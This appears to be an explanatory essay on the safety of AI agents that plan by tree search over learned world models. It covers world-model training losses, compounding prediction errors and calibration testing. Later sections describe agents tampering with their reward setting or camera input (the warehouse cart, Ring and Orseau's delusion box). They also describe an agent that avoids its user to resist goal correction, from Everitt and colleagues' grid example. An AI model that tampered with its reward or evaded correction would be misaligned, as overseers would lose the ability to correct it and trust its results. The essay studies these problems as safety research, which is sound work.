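# The safety of AI that plans by tree search over a learned world model

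## What a planning agent is made of, and the question about its parts

A planning agent is a computer program that chooses what to do by comparing the predicted consequences of its options. Its central component is a world model, which predicts the state that will follow from a given state and action. The agent uses the model to predict where several courses of action lead, scores the resulting states, and follows the course that scores best. Programs of this kind beat the best human players at Go and chess, and since 2023 researchers have built them from language models too. Engineers can build and test such an agent one part at a time, but researchers disagree about whether parts that are harmless separately can form a harmful agent.

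### Planning a journey

Suppose a traveller is at home at eight in the morning and wants to reach a clinic in the city as early as possible. The *state* is everything about her situation that affects her choice: where she is, what time it is, and perhaps how much money she has. An *action* is something she can do from that state, and the *action set* is everything she can do from it. For simplicity, she has two actions at home and two more at each place they lead to. These options form a *search tree*, in which home is the root, each action is a branch, and each branch ends at a predicted state.

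This tree is two actions deep, so her *horizon* is two. Because no branch reaches the clinic, she estimates from experience how long the rest of the trip takes from each stopping point. These estimates serve as a *value function*, a learned estimate of the total future score from a state, which a planner uses where the tree stops.

| First action | Second action | Estimate for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
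| Cycle to the station, 15 min | Fast train to Central, 30 min | 20 min | 65 min |
| Cycle to the station, 15 min | Slow train to Riverside, 50 min | 5 min | 70 min |
| Walk to the bus stop, 5 min | Coach to Central, 50 min | 20 min | 75 min |
| Walk to the bus stop, 5 min | Local bus to the ring road, 40 min | 35 min | 80 min |

She cycles. She would have walked if she had compared only the time that the first step takes. The score of a plan is r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H + V(s_H), where r is the score of each step (here, minus the minutes it takes), H is the horizon, s_H is the state predicted at the end and V is the value function. A planning agent computes this score for as many plans as its *search budget* allows. Usually it then carries out only the first action of the highest-scoring plan, observes the result and plans again. If the traveller sees at the station that the fast train is cancelled,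 she replans from there and takes the slow one.

Real problems branch much faster. With 30 actions at every state and a horizon of five, there are 24.3 million plans to compare, so most planners include a *proposer*, which picks a few actions to consider at each state. A proposer that keeps three of the 30 cuts the number of plans to 243, but it also excludes the other 27 actions at each state from the search.

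The traveller's world model is a timetable and some memory. An artificial agent's is usually a neural network. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It defines one as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, and puts understanding ahead of prediction. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by what it does. The model builds an internal state from the agent's history of observations and actions. Given that state and a new action, it returns probabilities for the next state, the next observation, the reward, any safety cost and whether the episode ends. This definition is more useful for judging a planner, because a search uses only the model's outputs. The internal state is a summary of what the agent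 has seen and done, and may leave out things that are present in the environment.

### From Go to language models

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds, and to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which joined model learning, planning and acting in one loop. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searched with the rules of the game as its world model and with networks trained partly on human games. AlphaZero (2017) was still given the rules, but it learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself, without human games. MuZero (2019) was not given the rules and instead learned a world model good enough for tree search. Wang and colleagues point out that this model does not reconstruct the agent's observations. In LLM-MCTS (2023),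 a language model generates candidate actions and estimates where they lead, and Monte Carlo tree search explores them. This search method grows the tree by simulating many continuations and favouring the promising ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, credits LLM-MCTS with setting the pattern for much later work. It also reports that RAP, another 2023 system, let a model with 33 billion parameters outperform GPT-4 on a block-stacking puzzle, where GPT-4 reasoned step by step without a search.

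### Max H's four parts and the code that joins them

The writer Max H put the question about parts in 2023, in a post on the forum LessWrong. The post sketched an agent loosely inspired by MuZero and by Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model and practise inside it, but aimed at the real world instead of games. Soon afterwards Max H quoted the sketch at length in *Paying the corrigibility tax*, a post about making such an agent easier for its operators to correct. The parts are these:

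- The action set holds everything the agent can do at the start. Max H's example is every function in Playwright, a software library for controlling web browsers, so the agent begins with a browser connected to the internet.
- The world model takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state, together with a predicted set of the actions available there. If the agent has really carried out the action, the model can take the resulting observation as an extra input.
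- The evaluator takes a state and returns a score. It could be a network trained on example worlds that people have scored, a hand-written formula, or a person reading a description of the state. Its scores need not add up to a coherent set of preferences.
- The proposer (Max H's "pruning heuristic") takes a state, the evaluator and the available actions, and returns the few actions to search. For each one it may also choose whether the agent should carry it out or only predict its result.

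Used in isolation, each part may be "as interpretable, transparent, and safe as you like", but Max H requires it to do its own task at least as well as a person could. Max H also assumes that no part is both able and inclined to break out of its role and act on its own account. This excludes what the field calls inner alignment failure, in which a trained component pursues a goal that its makers did not intend. Max H made this concession in the original argument, aiming to show that the agent could be dangerous even without such a failure.

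The code that joins the parts is short, Python-style pseudocode. It loads a world model and a proposer, builds an evaluator from worlds that people have scored, and sets a target score of ten million. It then defines a search routine that takes a state and a list of available actions. If the evaluator's score for the state exceeds the target, the routine stops, and a comment suggests halting the rest of the tree too. Otherwise, the routine passes the state to the proposer, which returns a shortlist of actions. For each of these, in parallel, the routine carries out the action and records the observation. It passes the state, action and observation to the world model, which returns a predicted next state and its available actions, and then calls itself on that state and those actions. The search starts from the current state, with the browser's functions as the available actions.

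Unlike the traveller at her kitchen table, this program, if run as written, carries out every action on every branch it explores. Its search takes place in the world, with half-finished plans running side by side. A comment marks the execution step as optional, and the accompanying text leaves the decision to the proposer. Max H notes that real execution keeps the world model accurate, but that an action may be irreversible, expensive or slow, or may interfere with other branches.

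The code also never ranks the branches. It uses the evaluator's score only to decide when to stop, so any other preference among branches has to come from the proposer, which receives the evaluator as an input. Max H accordingly expects the proposer to do most of the planning. A person in that role might write down ten broad plans, return the first step of each, and then return only the next step of each plan, branching again where a plan looked promising. The code does not set a horizon either. The search continues until a branch clears the target, the proposer returns nothing, or someone stops it. These omissions are not faults in the sketch, because Max H offers it as an illustration and not as a practical design (a couple of the variable names do not match). But a builder would have to settle each of these points, and each affects what the agent does.

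The browser example was hypothetical in 2023, but WebDreamer, which *World Models* (2026) describes, has since come fairly close to it. A language model simulates the results of clicking, typing and navigating, and the agent chooses its actions by tree search over the imagined pages. WebDreamer outperformed agents that react to one page at a time on WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of websites set up for testing. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) also reports that tree search significantly raises success rates on such web tasks, and says it is common to use one language model as both world model and proposer. In those agents, a single network serves as two of Max H's parts.

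### Systems that resemble a planning agent

A world model can shape an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't use it when acting. Wang and colleagues distinguish planning with a model, where a search queries the model at each decision, from learning from imagination, where the model generates practice runs to train a policy, a function that maps states directly to actions. Dreamer trains its policy this way. Once trained, such a policy may never query the model again, but it can retain biases from the imagined experience. A search produces a tree of predicted states and scores that people assessing the agent can examine, and replacing the evaluator changes the agent's choices at once. A trained policy produces no such tree and needs more training to reflect a change in scoring.

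A system may look ahead even if its program contains no search. In AXRP's *38.3* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Erik Jenner discussed his paper "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network". The paper concerns chess networks that get one forward pass, a single run from input to output, for each move. If training can produce look-ahead inside a network, then whether a system searches depends partly on what the network computes internally, which is much harder to check than the program's code.

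A language model that answers once is further from being a planning agent. In *Aligned foundation models don't imply aligned systems*, Max H calls a model a "trivial system" when it is run in the most obvious way, taking in a prompt and producing one token, which is a word or part of one. A single call to a commercial model repeats this step, feeding each token back in until the answer is complete. No code around the model compares predicted outcomes, and nothing happens with the text unless a person or another program acts on it. Max H argues that "aligned", meaning that something does what its makers or users want, properly describes systems, and that an aligned model may be part of an unaligned system.

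Web agents fall between the single answer and the full search, and *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) sorts them by how they plan. Step-by-step agents choose one action, read the new page and discard the alternatives, so their planning horizon is one step. Tree-search agents keep a record of the states they have explored. Other agents write a complete plan before they start, which the paper likens to depth-first search, where one branch is followed to its end before another is tried. The comparison seems generous when an agent writes only one plan, because it has not compared the consequences of that plan with those of any alternative.

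### What "harmless alone" means

A part is *harmless alone* if it does no harm when people use it for its own task, by itself, within the range of inputs on which its makers tested it. The definition includes "for its own task" because an evaluator only outputs a number, and without those words every evaluator would count as harmless, even one that gives its top score to a burning city. An evaluator's task is to score states as its makers would want, so it qualifies only if it does this on the states they tested. "By itself" means that no machinery turns the output into action. For example, a proposer that lists ten ways to raise money is harmless alone if a sensible person reads the list and picks from it. The range of testing matters because, inside a search, the evaluator scores states predicted by the world model, and these may be unlike any that a tester chose.

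An action set, a world model, an evaluator and a proposer may each be harmless alone. If a few lines of ordinary code join them, can the resulting agent do harm that none of the parts would have done, and which features of the parts, the search budget and the action set determine whether it does? Max H cautiously describes parts that are "(possibly) non-dangerous when used individually" combining into something more capable and probably more dangerous. One contrived example would be enough to show that such harm is possible, but a builder also needs to know how far good results on the parts are evidence about the whole agent.

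A commenter on *Aligned foundation models don't imply aligned systems* offered the analogy of a company, which may act against its customers' interests even though every employee believes they are serving those interests. Max H thought this was a decent analogy for the point about systems, but doubted that companies resemble a powerful planner, because they are not very good at steering towards any one precise outcome.

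The word "harm" covers two dangers that need different repairs. The first is *harm that no part represents*. Suppose the traveller has a car and a route planner whose states record only position and time. The quickest route passes a school gate just as the children arrive, but nothing in the planner represents children, so the search treats that street like any other. More generally, Wang and colleagues explain that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact that the agent needs to choose the safe action. Models like MuZero's are designed to keep what helps the task, which leaves them open to this problem. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot approaching an obstacle that has passed out of its view. The internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution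 leaves the robot too little time to stop.

The other danger is *harmful means that the search selects because they score well*. Suppose a neighbour's car stands in a shared drive with the keys in it. The world model correctly predicts that taking it will save twenty minutes and that the neighbour will miss work, but the evaluator scores plans only by time saved. The agent takes the car despite having predicted the harm, because doing so is part of the best-scoring plan. Prediction errors can contribute to either danger, since Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

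A more complete world model helps in the school gate example, because the evaluator can score what happens to the children once they appear in the predicted state. It doesn't help with the neighbour's car. It may even make matters worse, because a search that looks further ahead with more accurate predictions finds more ways to raise the score. Max H lists a better world model among the upgrades that could turn a safe agent into a dangerous one. Preventing the agent from using harmful means requires changing the evaluator, the proposer or the limits on what the agent can do.

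## Learning the model that predicts states

Engineers write a world model by hand only where they know the rules, as in chess. Elsewhere they train a network on many thousands of records, each containing an observation, the action that followed, and the next observation. The network predicts the next step, and a formula called the *loss* measures how far the prediction is from the record. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The loss therefore determines what the model's internal state, or *latent state*, retains, and training doesn't push the network to keep a fact that wouldn't help lower the loss.

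Suppose a warehouse cart with a camera earns a point for each box it delivers, and a worker has just stepped behind a shelf beside its route. The planner can allow for the worker only if the latent state still records that someone is there, and that depends on how the engineers trained the model. There are four main ways to train it.

### Reconstructing observations

In the Dreamer agents, an encoder compresses each image into a latent state, a second network predicts the next latent state from the action, and a decoder redraws the image. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), the loss in DreamerV3 balances the quality of the redrawn image against a penalty for latent states that are hard to predict. The model also learns to predict reward and whether the episode continues. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the DreamerV3 paper, stopped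 either reconstruction or the reward and value predictions from shaping the latent state, and found that the agent depended mostly on reconstruction.

A state trained this way tends to keep information about whatever is visible, whether or not it affects reward, so it probably includes some information about a worker in plain view. But the loss adds up errors over the whole image, so a hand at the far end of the aisle contributes far less than the floor because it covers far fewer pixels. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) notes that decoders can favour visual fidelity over the dynamics that matter for control. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which predictable but irrelevant backgrounds used up the model's capacity.

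The most capable model in this line is probably Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) and trained on 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft. One network learns to compress and redraw the frames, and another predicts the compressed frames from mouse and keyboard actions. With action labels for only 100 hours of the video, the predictions reached 85% of the fully labelled model's score on one measure of image quality and matched it on another. A person playing inside the imagined game completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the best earlier model. A policy trained entirely in this imagined game then found diamonds in 0.7% of real episodes, the first to do so without any practice in the real game. However, the model stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change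 for no reason. If the cart's model had the same limit, a worker who had been out of sight for ten seconds could disappear from its predictions.

### Predicting only reward, value and policy

MuZero's training takes a stretch of recorded play, runs the model forward K steps along the recorded actions, and makes three comparisons at each step:

- the predicted reward with the reward the agent received;
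- the predicted policy, which serves as the proposer, with the share of visits that the tree search gave each action;
- the predicted value with the real rewards of the next n steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after.

The loss sums these errors over the K steps. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that no term compares a predicted state with a later observation. The aim is *value equivalence*, which means that planning in the model should give the same result as planning in the real environment, even if the model's states don't resemble real ones. The original paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), argues that if an agent learns its model separately from its planning, it cannot adapt the model to suit planning, so modelling errors may compound.

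Training encourages such a model to track workers if collisions in the training data stopped the cart and reduced its deliveries, but not if the cart knocked people aside and carried on. The approach remains in use in 2026. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on MuZero and covers four successors. TD-MPC2, which Wang and colleagues put in the same family, applies a similar idea to many continuous control tasks.

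### Predicting learned features

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, also skips the decoder, but it does compare predicted states with observations. An encoder turns the real next image into a set of numbers called *features*, and the loss measures how far the predicted features are from the real ones. If the encoder gives every image the same features, the predictions can be perfectly accurate but useless. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) lists the usual remedies for this collapse, which are to add a loss term that discourages it or to take the target features from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

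*V-JEPA 2* (2025) first trained an encoder on 22 million videos and images by predicting the features of missing parts. It then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot arm video, which included failed attempts and had no reward labels. To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal, samples many action sequences, predicts where each leads and repeatedly refines those that end closest to the goal's features. It replans after every action. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm reached a target position every time, picked up a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved a cup to a new place in 80% when given photographs of the intermediate stages. Planning took 16 seconds per action. A video-generating model took four minutes per action to examine a tenth as many candidates, and did worse on most tasks. V-JEPA 2 was sensitive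 to camera position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

Meta's *RoboJEPA* shows how far this approach had come by October 2026. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to eight billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell as the models grew, along a curve that they could extrapolate from small models to large ones, and lower error correlated with better planning. Given one photograph of the final goal, the largest model succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place tasks on a real arm. These rates are respectable for a robot with no task-specific training, but far too low for one working near people.

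These models drop detail that is hard to predict, and how they drop it matters for safety. Both V-JEPA 2's planner and RoboJEPA predict a single future and train on absolute error, which is lowest when the prediction is the median. If the worker steps out in 40% of otherwise identical situations, the best single prediction is the empty-aisle value for any feature that has one value when the worker appears and another when nobody does. A 40% hazard can therefore vanish from the prediction even though the model has learned to minimise its loss. *VJEPA* (2026) presents a probabilistic version, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that only theory and toy experiments support it.

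It is still an open question whether to keep the decoder. Several 2026 descendants of Dreamer have dropped it. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) matches the latent state to features of the current image. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) predicts the features of the next image and reports gains on tasks that need long memory. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) matches the original Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game. However, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that a reconstruction loss improved the policies it trained. That paper also cites LeWorldModel, which planned better without a decoder, and suggests that compact states help planning while rich states help policy learning.

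If that is right, builders who want a planner to perform better have a reason to remove the part that makes its state easiest to inspect. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends using reconstruction to trace what a compressed state has lost, even if reconstruction is not the training goal. Builders can train a decoder afterwards, as Zholus and colleagues did, but its pictures can be misleading. Their decoder generates frames between the ones that the model predicts, so some of what it shows was never in the model's state.

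### Predicting the next screen

A language model can serve as the world model for an agent that works through a browser or a terminal. Its basic training task is to predict the next token of text, and the loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A builder can give the model a screen and an action and ask for the resulting screen, with or without first training it further on logs of real sessions. The model brings broad knowledge of how software behaves, which no robot dataset supplies. But Wang and colleagues caution that broad skill at generating text is not enough to show that a model can predict what a particular action will do.

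These models keep only what people write down and what screens display. On a Unix system, the command that deletes a folder prints nothing when it succeeds, so the next screen is an empty prompt whether the folder held temporary files or the only copy of somebody's thesis. A model can predict that screen perfectly and still leave out the loss of the files, unless the builder also trains it to predict the contents of the disk.

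A description in words can also be factually inaccurate or unfaithful to its context, two errors that Wang and colleagues distinguish. For example, "The checkout page asks for a delivery address" may be true of most shops but false of the page the agent has open. WebDreamer's results on test websites suggest that such predictions are good enough to improve an agent's choices, but there is less evidence on safety. In their review of 163 works, Wang and colleagues count studies of language agents only as background unless the studies test what depends on a learned world model.

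### When a state is good enough for the task but not for safety

Wang and colleagues call the underlying problem a difference between *task sufficiency* and *safety sufficiency*, neither of which implies the other. The model computes a latent state z from the agent's full history h. The state is sufficient for the task if, for every plan, the expected reward given z equals the expected reward given h. It is sufficient for safety if the same holds for the plan's expected harm.

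Suppose two histories of the cart differ in whether a worker has just stepped behind the shelf. Cutting the corner delivers the box on time in both cases, so a state that merges the two histories loses nothing the task needs. Suppose also that a worker is there in one such history out of fifty, and that cutting the corner hits a hidden worker 20% of the time. The best possible prediction from the merged state is then a 0.4% chance of injury every time, which is correct on average but fifty times too low when a worker is present. Search from the merged state can't correct this error, because the state doesn't record whether a worker stepped behind the shelf.

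The natural fix is to make the model predict harm as well. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) adds two predictions to a model in MuZero's family: the safety cost of each step and the total safety cost still to come. The loss includes errors in both, which encourages the model to keep information in its state that helps predict violations. The resulting agent came close to zero violations on a set of simulated control tasks.

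This protects people only against harms that somebody has named and measured. A cost for collisions does not make the model keep information about noise, privacy or a blocked fire exit. Latyshev and colleagues also acknowledge that gathering the data conflicts with safety, because learning an accurate model requires encountering some unsafe states. Wang and colleagues point out that a feature's irrelevance to reward is not evidence that it is irrelevant to safety cost, so a builder cannot infer from good task performance that a feature is safe to discard.

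### How errors compound

A planner uses the model to predict one step, treats the result as the new state, and predicts again. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that all H steps are right is p^H.

| Chance that one step is right | All 10 steps right | All 50 right | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
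| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it gets every step right falls below 50% at 69 steps. This calculation is a good reason not to trust one-step accuracy, but it is misleading in several ways.

Errors are not independent, because models are more accurate in some places than in others. Suppose a model is always right in the familiar half of the warehouse and right 98% of the time in the unfamiliar half. Its average accuracy is 99%, but if each 100-step prediction stays in one half, 57% of them are faultless, well above the 37% in the table. All of the failures happen in the unfamiliar half. A builder who looks only at the average will miss this, and the hazards may well be in that half.

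The formula also treats every step as either right or wrong. For quantities such as position, the accumulated error depends on whether the system shrinks or stretches earlier errors. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after H steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)). If ε is one centimetre and L = 0.9, as for a ball settling into a bowl, the total never exceeds ten centimetres. With L = 1.1, as for a ball rolling off a ridge, the bound is 57 centimetres after 20 steps and more than 11 metres after 50. L may also rise along the way, since a wrong predicted state may be unlike anything in the training data.

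Replanning after each action helps a great deal because every search starts from a fresh observation, so prediction errors build up only over the planning horizon, not the whole task. It doesn't help if the first action was irreversible, or if the hazard lies further ahead than the model can reliably predict.

Builders can also address the problem in training. *V-JEPA 2* includes a loss on two-step predictions, in which the model predicts the second step from its own first output. Zholus and colleagues found that two steps were too few for a task where the arm has to go around an obstacle. Larger models were barely better, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. When they trained on ten-step predictions in the final phase, performance rose steadily with computing power. They also raised the image resolution in that phase, so the longer predictions may not explain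 all of the improvement.

### Judging unfamiliar policies

A model learns the consequences of the actions in its data, and the data usually come from the agent's own policy. Planning is only useful if it can find something better than that policy, so it needs predictions about behaviour that the data may barely contain. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well MuZero's learned models predict the results of such behaviour. It compared the total reward that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence actually earned, using 30 agents trained on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

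Predictions a step or so ahead were nearly perfect for the agent's own policy, and the error grew steadily up to the five or ten steps used in training. He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose it. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments. Models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This seriously limits planning, because a deeper search won't find a good plan that the model rates as poor.

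In the final experiment, He and colleagues removed the learned proposer, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the value function with random continuations inside the model. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the proposer restored, planning did modestly better than the proposer's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and no better in Breakout. Their explanation is that the proposer not only saves time but also keeps the search among actions where the model is accurate.

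For someone assembling an agent from parts, this is the most important result about world models. Installing a broader proposer to find better plans also sends the search to where the model's predictions are worst. The model's weights haven't changed and its old test results are still true, but those results no longer describe the predictions the planner relies on. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the study covers only three simple deterministic environments and tests MuZero without the extra losses that some successors add. They suspected that training on a richer signal, such as reconstruction, might help the model generalise better when data are scarce.

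Later work is not very reassuring on that point. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn from images, froze their world models, and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. They then tested the new policies in the real game, where scores run from −21 (losing every point) to 21.

| Agent | Score of the original agent | Score of a new policy trained in its frozen model |
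|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

For each of the four agents tested, the new policies did worse than the originals in at least 22 of 26 Atari games. Some of this fall may come from policies that learned to exploit the models' mistakes, but not all of it, because the imagined games still went wrong when Lu and colleagues ran each model with an independent policy trained in the real game. The ball vanished or reversed direction, a paddle disappeared, or the player's action had no effect.

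Lu and colleagues suggest that a strong agent can contain such a weak model because new experience keeps correcting the model during training, so it only has to be right near the current policy. When they froze the models partway through training, two of the five agents clearly got worse and one did not, so this is at most part of the explanation. These agents don't search at decision time, and each result rests on one training run, so the numbers don't carry over directly to planners. But a planner also needs its model to be right about behaviour that did not produce the data.

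Lu and colleagues also tried adding an extra loss on the pixels that show the ball. It raised the scores of four of the five models by 6 to 12 points, though all stayed far below 21. Like the added safety costs, this fix requires someone to know beforehand which detail matters.

### What a builder should check

**Multi-step error.** The builder runs the model along recorded actions for at least as many steps as the planner will look ahead, and plots the error at each step. If the curve bends sharply upwards, the model is compounding its own errors, and the planning horizon should end before the bend. The builder should plot a separate curve for actions that the usual policy rarely takes. If that curve is much steeper, the model is reliable only with its current proposer. One-step accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that it need not track how well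 the agent performs. They also propose counting *decision-critical* errors, which change a safety-relevant judgement such as which plans are permissible or which ranks safest. For example, a ten-centimetre error can be decision-critical beside a worker but trivial in an empty aisle.

**Calibration.** If a model is calibrated, about 10% of the cases where it gives a 10% chance of collision end in one. If 30% do, the model is overconfident, and the planner will accept risks that its builder meant to rule out. A model that predicts a single future gives no probabilities to check. A common substitute is to train several models on the same data and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but this measure also needs testing. It misses errors that all the models share, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which such uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance. The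 builder also has to test calibration separately on hazardous situations. In the example of the cart's merged histories, a prediction of 0.4% passes a calibration test on all histories but fails badly on those with a hidden worker. Ideally, the builder also tests the plans that the search selects, because these tend to be the ones the model overrates.

**Coverage of rare hazards.** If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 steps, a model that never predicts it is still right 99.99% of the time. Because high overall accuracy can hide this failure, the builder needs to measure what share of hazards the model predicts on a separate set of hazardous cases. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect the hazard from the latent state, helps to locate the fault. Suppose the hazard is a worker in the machine's path. If the probe can't detect the worker, the encoder has probably dropped that information.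 If the probe detects the worker but the model still predicts a clear path, the error is in the predicted dynamics.

A system can complete many trials without an accident and still be unsafe. After n independent trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, so 3,000 clean runs are compatible with one accident in every thousand. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in a fixed training dataset. If they don't, test cases drawn from the same data will lack them too, so the builder has to stage or simulate them.

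## Choosing what the search scores

Even with an accurate world model, a planner is only as good as the score it searches for, and the builder must choose which part of the prediction the evaluator scores. Suppose a camera above the warehouse's loading bay counts the boxes in view. A program multiplies the count by a setting, normally one point per box, and sends the result to the cart as its reward. The cart has an arm for lifting boxes and a network connection for receiving orders, through which it can also reach the program's settings page.

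The builder can choose among three kinds of score:

- *Reward scoring* adds up the reward signals that the agent will receive, Σ r_t.
- *Observation scoring* applies a fixed formula g to what the sensors will show, Σ g(o_t).
- *State scoring* applies the agent's present goal to what will be true in the world, Σ R(s_t; θ_now), where θ_now stands for the goal's settings at the moment of planning.

Here r_t, o_t and s_t are the model's predictions for step t, and each sum runs to the horizon. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the evaluator counts only the last step. The planner compares three plans, and the world model correctly predicts the results of each.

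| Plan | Reward scoring | Observation scoring | State scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver three boxes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hang a photograph of 20 boxes in front of the camera | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Change the setting to 100 points per box, then deliver one | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The cart changes the setting if the search scores reward, hangs up the photograph if it scores observations, and delivers the boxes only if it scores states. No part has malfunctioned in any of these cases, and separate tests of the counting program, the network connection and the world model would have found nothing wrong. The problem arises because the cart's available actions can affect the machinery that produces the score.

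Reward scoring is harmless in some agents. MuZero plans with predicted rewards and values, but no move on a Go board can change how the winner is decided. V-JEPA 2's planner is closer to observation scoring, since it compares predicted image features with those of a goal photograph. In principle, holding a print of that photograph in front of the camera would score as well as reaching the goal.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates the general problem with an agent that should put an apricot on a plate. The designers intend putting a real apricot there to be the only effective way to produce the reward. A more capable agent has other ways, such as changing how the reward button affects its inputs. *Environmental goals* concludes that goals that are simple functions of an agent's direct inputs will not work for sufficiently advanced agents.

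### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of goal would lead an ideal agent to tamper with its own inputs. They gave the agent a *delusion box*, a device between the environment and the agent's sensors. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at each step to show anything.

Their reward-seeking agent, whose reward lies between 0 and 1, programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. It does so at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. The threshold is 67% at r = 0.5 and 91% at r = 0.9. An agent that does well at its real task has less to gain from the box, but for any r below 1, a high enough probability makes it switch. Such an agent may work honestly for months only because it hasn't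 yet learned enough about its sensors to switch.

The box also defeats two goals that involve no reward signal. An agent that scores a point when its observations match a target will fake those observations whenever that is quicker than reaching the target. An agent that scores points for predicting its inputs uses the box to make them trivially predictable. Both lose sight of their environment, whereas the reward-seeking agent can alter its reward and leave its other inputs alone. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because the box hides the environment it is trying to learn about, but that goal is little help to someone who needs the agent to do a particular task.

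Ring and Orseau argue for their claims more often than they strictly prove them, and no computer could run their idealised agents. But a planner that scores plans by reward makes the same calculation as their reward-seeking agent, only with a smaller search and a worse model.

### Judging the future by the present goal

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish tampering with the function that computes the reward, like changing the cart's setting, from tampering with its input, like hanging up the photograph. For each, they look for designs in which tampering is not an *instrumental goal*, something the agent pursues because it helps achieve something else. Such a design should keep working as the agent becomes more capable, while locks and encryption may not, because a better planner may find a way around them.

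Their remedy for the first kind, *current-reward-function optimisation*, changes one subscript in the score. A standard agent planning at time k maximises Σ R(s_t; θ_t), so it scores each future state by whatever goal it will have by then. The modified agent maximises Σ R(s_t; θ_k), so it scores every future state by the goal it has at time k. Under this score, the cart gains nothing by raising the points per box to 100, because it still values a box at one point when it compares the plans.

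Everitt and colleagues show why the details matter with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that directly change the reward for rocks or diamonds. A standard agent uses these tiles to make both valuable and collects everything.

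An agent that scores plans by its present goal can resist correction if it accurately predicts its own later behaviour. It foresees that a corrected goal would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. If it is instead deliberately designed to ignore this and plan as though its present goal will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

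Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two to the builder, who may care more about protecting the goal from accidents or about being able to change it. The blind spot also simplifies the program, because the planner needn't predict future goals. Their result holds only if nothing in the world reacts directly to the goal's settings and the score depends only on states. For example, if a trading partner could inspect the agent's goal and would cooperate only with agents that had certain goals, the agent would have a reason to change its own.

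Because of this blind spot, the agent can't prepare for corrections it could have foreseen. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that can. One treats the intended goal as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. On the grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user's update is trustworthy. But the builder has to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and a mistake there may lead the agent to dismiss valid corrections. The agent may also gather evidence in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The other design scores states by the goal that the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. This limits the agent's influence over the goal, but the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

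### Connecting the evaluator to the model's state

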